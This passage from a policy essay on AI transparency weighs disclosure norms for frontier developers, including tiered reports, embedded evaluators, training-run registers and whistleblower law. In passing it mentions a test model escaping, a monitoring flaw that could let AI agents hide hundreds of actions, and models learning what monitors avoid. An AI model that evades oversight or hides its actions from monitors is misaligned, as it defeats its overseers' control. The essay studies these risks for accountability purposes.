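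In all of these cases, customers would see an ordinary chatbot company and couldn't tell that the stronger model existed. Biden's order would have required the company, whatever its revenue, to tell the federal government about the model before training began.

### What investors learn

Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic has done, brings different duties. Before selling shares on an American stock market, a company must file a registration statement that describes its business and main risks, and investors can sue if the statement is misleading. The company must then publish regular reports. Anyone can read these documents, unlike the summaries that go to California.

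The test is whether a fact is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An unreleased model might be material if the company had spent billions on it or expected the model to replace its main product. But the company could describe the spending and the general risk without revealing what the model can do. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that silence alone does not break the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. A company that tells investors its most advanced models are under control therefore takes a legal risk if it leaves out a test in which one escaped.

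Securities rules can require disclosure sooner than AI laws do. Under a rule adopted in 2023, a listed company must generally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If thieves copied the weights of Anthropic's best model, investors might hear about it within a week or two, even though SB 53 would not require a report unless someone died or was injured.

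But investors and the public worry about different things. A 1% chance of a disaster that killed thousands of people might affect a share price less than losing a large customer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had long been listed when Google DeepMind began restricting its research papers, and securities law did not prevent those restrictions. The disclosure rules for listed companies also don't apply to Safe Superintelligence, or any other company, while it stays private.

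### What an employee can report

Hiding a project is not in itself illegal, which limits the protection for an employee who reports one. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. An employee who reports only that a secret model exists may have no protection, but has a much stronger case when reporting that the company left a serious risk assessment out of its summary to the state.

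SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people with authority inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, so it would not have protected the people who spoke anonymously to Axios about unreleased models.

An engineer on the hidden project might have no safety duties and so fall outside this part of the law. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation, but it helps less when a project is dangerous but legal.

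If a covered employee sues, they must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on their investigations. But if only a dozen people know about a project, managers may easily guess who complained.

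Illinois will have similar whistleblower protections from January 2027. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has had a similar ban on retaliation since 1 October 2026. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect people who go public if their earlier reports brought no proper response or if the danger is imminent. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for similar protection in their 2024 open letter, but the directive would do little for someone working only in California.

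A stock-market listing gives an American company's employees federal protection if they tell a supervisor about suspected fraud against shareholders. Employees of private companies can also report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. In either case, the employee would have to connect the hidden project to a breach of securities law, and showing that the project was dangerous would not be enough.

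## Which disclosure norms would change the incentives?

Disclosure norms can't remove every motive for secrecy, but they can make AI developers more open by protecting commercial methods and penalizing developers for hiding anything else. In the most promising approach, developers give the public a summary and give regulators and outside evaluators the sensitive details, and the evaluators can announce what a company refused to show them.

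A norm can change a developer's incentives by reducing the disadvantages of openness, increasing those of secrecy, or letting developers see that a rival is holding back. The table shows which of these effects each of six proposals would have.

| Norm | Makes openness cheaper? | Makes hiding costlier? | Makes a rival's restraint visible? | Motive it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered disclosure | Yes | Only if someone checks the reports | Rarely | Fear of regulators and courts |
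| Embedded evaluators | Yes | If they can report refusals | Possibly | Wish for private control of a system |
| Registering large training runs | A little | If fines are large | Partly | Fear of sabotage |
| Deadline for announcing new capabilities | No | Yes | Rarely | Protecting a lead |
| Legal protection for outside testers | No | For released models only | No | Every motive for hiding an unreleased model |
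| Disclosure if rivals reciprocate | Yes | A little | Yes | Plans to cheat or seize power |

### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. The table gives examples from each of their four categories, with the risks they see and the protections they suggest. RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro test skill in AI research and programming.

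| Category | Sample items | Risk to the developer | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro; share of in-house computing that goes to internal models | Rivals learn its research strategy and may speed up | Short delays, rough figures, confidential reports |
| Usage | Tasks; how long a model works without human steering; share of training changes that an expert reviews | Rivals learn its workflows; thin oversight attracts criticism | Broad public description, detail for trusted outsiders |
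| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers or the model itself learn what to avoid | Redacted public version, secure sharing of documents |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | The public sees weak procedures | Public summary, confidential review |

Tiered disclosure gives the public a summary and gives regulators or trusted evaluators the sensitive detail. For example, a company could tell a regulator at once which family a new model belongs to, and tell the public a little later.

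Charnock and colleagues expect some companies to be unwilling to answer all their questions, so they chose four that they think bring large benefits with few drawbacks. A company would say what worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

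They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. They prefer a regular report to a section in the document that accompanies a new release, because some internal work never leads to a particular release.

### What each reader would learn about one model

Suppose a company has an unreleased model that helps write the training code for its successor. Charnock and colleagues largely let developers decide what goes in the public report. The table shows one possible division, with invented figures.

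| Question | The public | A regulator | An evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it differ from the models on sale? | It is clearly better at finding software flaws | Full test scores | The model and earlier versions of it |
| How much of the company's in-house computing does it use? | No answer | 60% | Usage records |
| What does it do? | Coding and producing training data | Writes training code, for up to two days without human steering | Samples of the code and of the model's reasoning |
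| How many training changes does an expert review? | About half | 48% | Changes chosen at random |
| What are the safeguards? | Software that monitors the model's actions | The software caught 170 of 200 staged violations | The software itself, to try to defeat |
| Who can use it? | A few hundred staff | 340 staff, five of them without restrictions | Interviews with some of them |

Rivals would learn from the public column that better flaw-finding is possible, but not how to achieve it. The regulator could ask why five people have unrestricted access, and the evaluator could check whether the company's figures are accurate.

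An evaluator can check a figure quickly. If a company claims that experts review 48% of changes but the real share is 30%, a random sample of 200 changes would almost certainly expose the discrepancy, because chance would rarely move the result by more than seven percentage points. But the evaluator must choose the sample. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose the first set of records that investigators saw, and their findings changed when they saw a fuller set.

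Publishing the share of computing power that goes to internal models would help show rivals that a company was holding back. But Charnock and colleagues would keep that share confidential if publishing it might intensify a race. A regulator could instead announce only whether each company had stayed below an agreed share.

### When disclosure changes nothing

Critics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that makes a company look accountable without changing what it does. A company could truthfully report that experts review only 5% of its training changes and change nothing. The report would help only if customers, investors or officials acted on it.

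*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and outsiders can check their safety claims. These checks can help catch false reports, but when a truthful report reveals a problem, a government that wants it fixed also needs the power to order a fix or stop the work.

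Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports form a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. That seems optimistic for unreleased models, since the contrary evidence might never come out.

A company can also publish its best results and leave out the rest. A fixed list of questions makes this harder because readers can see which ones the company skipped. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers might treat the list as a maximum, use a rival's weaker procedures to justify their own, or avoid examining their own practices closely so that they have nothing bad to report. Confidential reviews would make it less embarrassing to look for problems, but the public would learn less about them.

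Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it also gives them a reason to record less about their failures.

In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the mistake involved an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine for near misses that developers report within days, but keep them liable for actual harm.

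Reporting can also favour large companies. If it costs $1 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $2 billion, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come from the initial setup. Exempting companies with little revenue would protect small ones, but it would also exempt some that have billions of dollars to spend on training. A better rule would base the duty to report on the size of the training run and require only a short update when a model's risks have barely changed.

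### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works at an AI developer with access to unreleased systems. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

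On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff. Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment and to provide "employee-like access".

OpenAI has since arranged something narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. ITPro reports that their access can include source code, training data and earlier versions of models, depending on the assessment. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only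 two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Each assessor has a different job. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could subvert the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI described the scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed, in a footnote cited in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

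Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme overall but concluded that it did not meet Altman's September pledge.

#### Who chooses and who pays

The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first is Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture could still do good work, but an unfavourable report might put income from its other business with Anthropic at risk.

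Non-profit evaluators can avoid taking payment from the companies they assess if they have donors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access.

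A levy on all frontier developers could fund evaluations without letting any company choose the evaluators. A public body would collect the money and assign them. It would need its own expert staff and enough independence to resist pressure from both the companies and the government.

#### Who can silence them

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two unnamed people told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information,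 not to approve full reports.

The companies have some reason for caution. Evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, and their security can fail. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But the details that show how dangerous a model is would often help a competitor too.

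Redaction is less harmful if readers know that it happened. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. One of the flaws could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

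The November agreements are better in this respect. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

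But Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model, so it could discover a serious fault and be unable to tell the public. Its report could therefore improve OpenAI's safety work without telling the public more about the company's most secret systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could use, provided the delay has a fixed limit.

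Employees need to feel safe talking to evaluators too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even so, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

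#### Confirming that a rival has paused

METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other had paused a training run, without passing on anything else. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed a rule that would stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets but make this kind of confirmation harder. As a compromise, separate teams from one organisation could be allowed to tell each other only yes or no on whether a run had paused.

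Evaluators also can't guarantee that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Evaluators are better able to confirm facts, such as how many staff use a model or whether a promised safeguard exists.

### What nobody reports about automated research

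In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no frontier company or leading hardware supplier systematically reports how much of its research AI has automated. They also found that outsiders have no regular figures for how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI produced.

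METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 provides some of the missing information, but it covers only one period. Without regular figures from several companies, nobody can tell whether Anthropic is unusual.

Sarma and colleagues propose policy options that are meant to work whether automation is fast or slow. Regular reporting would fit that aim. It would give governments an early warning if AI's share of the research rose quickly, and if AI did little of the research, the reports would take some effort and reveal nothing alarming. Sarma and colleagues also point out that AI research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems.

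The three figures carry different commercial risks. A rival would learn little from hearing that AI writes 70% of a company's code, but might react strongly to news that half the company's computing power now goes to AI-run experiments. So the first figure could be public and the second confidential. Companies would also need common definitions. Otherwise, one might count only experiments that AI designed, while another counted every experiment in which AI wrote some code.

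### Registration before training

A government that kept a register of large training runs would know about a model before it existed. The developer might give its name, the location of the data centre, the planned amount of computing power and the start date. These details don't reveal a training method, but rivals would like to know the size and timing of a run, so the full register should be confidential.

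A register deters a company from hiding a run only if the fine is large enough compared with the gain. If hiding a run is worth *g* to the company and officials have a chance *q* of discovering it, the fine must exceed *g*/*q*. Suppose hiding a run is worth $100 million and officials would discover one hidden run in five. The fine would have to exceed $500 million. A $1 million fine, California's current maximum for breaking its reporting rules, would cost the company $200,000 on average. If chip sellers and cloud providers also had to report large customers, officials might discover four hidden runs in five, and a fine just above $125 million would be enough.

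The register could also make restraint visible. If an official announced that no company had registered a training run above an agreed size, each developer would know that a rival had either stopped such runs or broken the law. That would be weaker evidence than an inspection, but better than a chief executive's word.

Registration would miss dangerous models that need less computing power than the threshold. A company could also train a model just below the threshold and improve it later in small steps, so the threshold should count later training of the same model. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and recommend a way to update or replace them as the technology changes.

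A government that feared sabotage would have little reason to register its own project with anyone abroad, since an attacker could use the entry to find it. The register might also help the government that held it to seize a promising project.

### A deadline for announcing new abilities

A disclosure deadline would stop companies from keeping an important capability secret indefinitely. Under a 60-day rule, OpenAI would have had to announce GPT-4's main abilities about four months before it released the model. The rule would not have required the company to release the model or explain how it worked.

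If the developer decides what counts as a new ability, it can call each improvement too small to announce. A rule could instead name certain tests and set a score that triggers the disclosure deadline. But the developer could then avoid running the tests, so the rule would also have to require them at regular intervals. With tests every 30 days and a 60-day deadline, the public would learn of a new ability at most 90 days after it appeared, assuming the tests could detect it.

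Of all the proposals, a disclosure deadline conflicts most directly with developers' wish to protect a lead. Rivals would learn from the announcement that an approach had worked, and some might speed up. A deadline would therefore make most sense for abilities that outsiders need time to prepare for, such as breaking into well-protected computers. A new way to make a chatbot write better poetry could stay secret without much harm. If others could repeat a discovery just from knowing it was possible, the developer could tell a regulator by the deadline and announce it publicly later.

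### Protecting outside testers

A researcher who probes a company's model without permission may lose their account or face a lawsuit for breaking the terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise that this won't happen if the researcher follows certain rules. OpenAI has offered one for security research that follows its guidelines. But a company can write the guidelines narrowly or change them after an embarrassing discovery.

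Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear safe harbours for outside evaluators. A law could protect researchers who acted in good faith, avoided harming users and gave the company time to fix a dangerous flaw. That would make it harder to hide faults in released models, because a company could no longer threaten the people who found them.

It would do much less about secret projects, since outsiders can't test a model they can't access. It might give a company another reason to keep an awkward model in house. Legislators could partly make up for this by protecting employees who give information to an approved evaluator. OpenAI would then at least have faced a legal test of whether it dismissed employees for their contact with evaluators.

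### Disclosure that depends on rivals

A company that fears falling behind may be willing to disclose something only if its rivals do too. OpenAI and Anthropic did this on a small scale in 2025 when they tested each other's public models. Pachocki went further by publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores, but other companies could read them without publishing their own.

If an intermediary collects the answers and releases them together, the arrangement should not require every company to join. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, there is only a 33% chance that all five will agree but a 94% chance that at least three will, so a rule that takes effect with three members is much more likely to start. Companies that stay out could still read whatever the members published, so the members might share the most sensitive figures only with each other. That would make joining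 more attractive but leave the public with less information, and it might raise questions under competition law.

Companies could exchange figures on training runs or computing power through an intermediary to see whether the others are holding back. But a company that plans to cheat may join to see what its rivals are doing, so the intermediary would need evaluators to check the figures before releasing them.

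### What a refusal reveals

Disclosure norms can make silence more informative even if some developers ignore them. Suppose one of ten developers stays silent to hide a serious failure. If three of the other nine publish reports, seven developers are silent, and each has a 14% chance of being the one with the failure. If eight of the nine publish, only two are silent, and the chance rises to 50%. Customers, insurers and regulators then have good reason to question those two, even though nobody has forced either to reveal anything.

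Like inspections, a disclosure norm works only if honest developers can easily comply, so tiered disclosure matters. A norm that demanded full training recipes, or reports that small companies couldn't afford, would lead honest developers to stay silent too.

Outsiders also have to know that a company refused. METR assessed four companies' internal models in early 2026 and tentatively planned another assessment for later that year. If one of the four dropped out, outsiders would notice. If a company had never taken part, it would be harder to tell whether it had refused or had not been invited, unless METR published a list of the companies it had invited.

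A hostile developer could publish a false report instead of staying silent. Evaluators would make that harder by asking to see the evidence, and a developer that refused would again stand out. But evaluators can't ask for evidence from a project they don't know about, so disclosure norms can't replace the search for chips, power supplies and people willing to talk.
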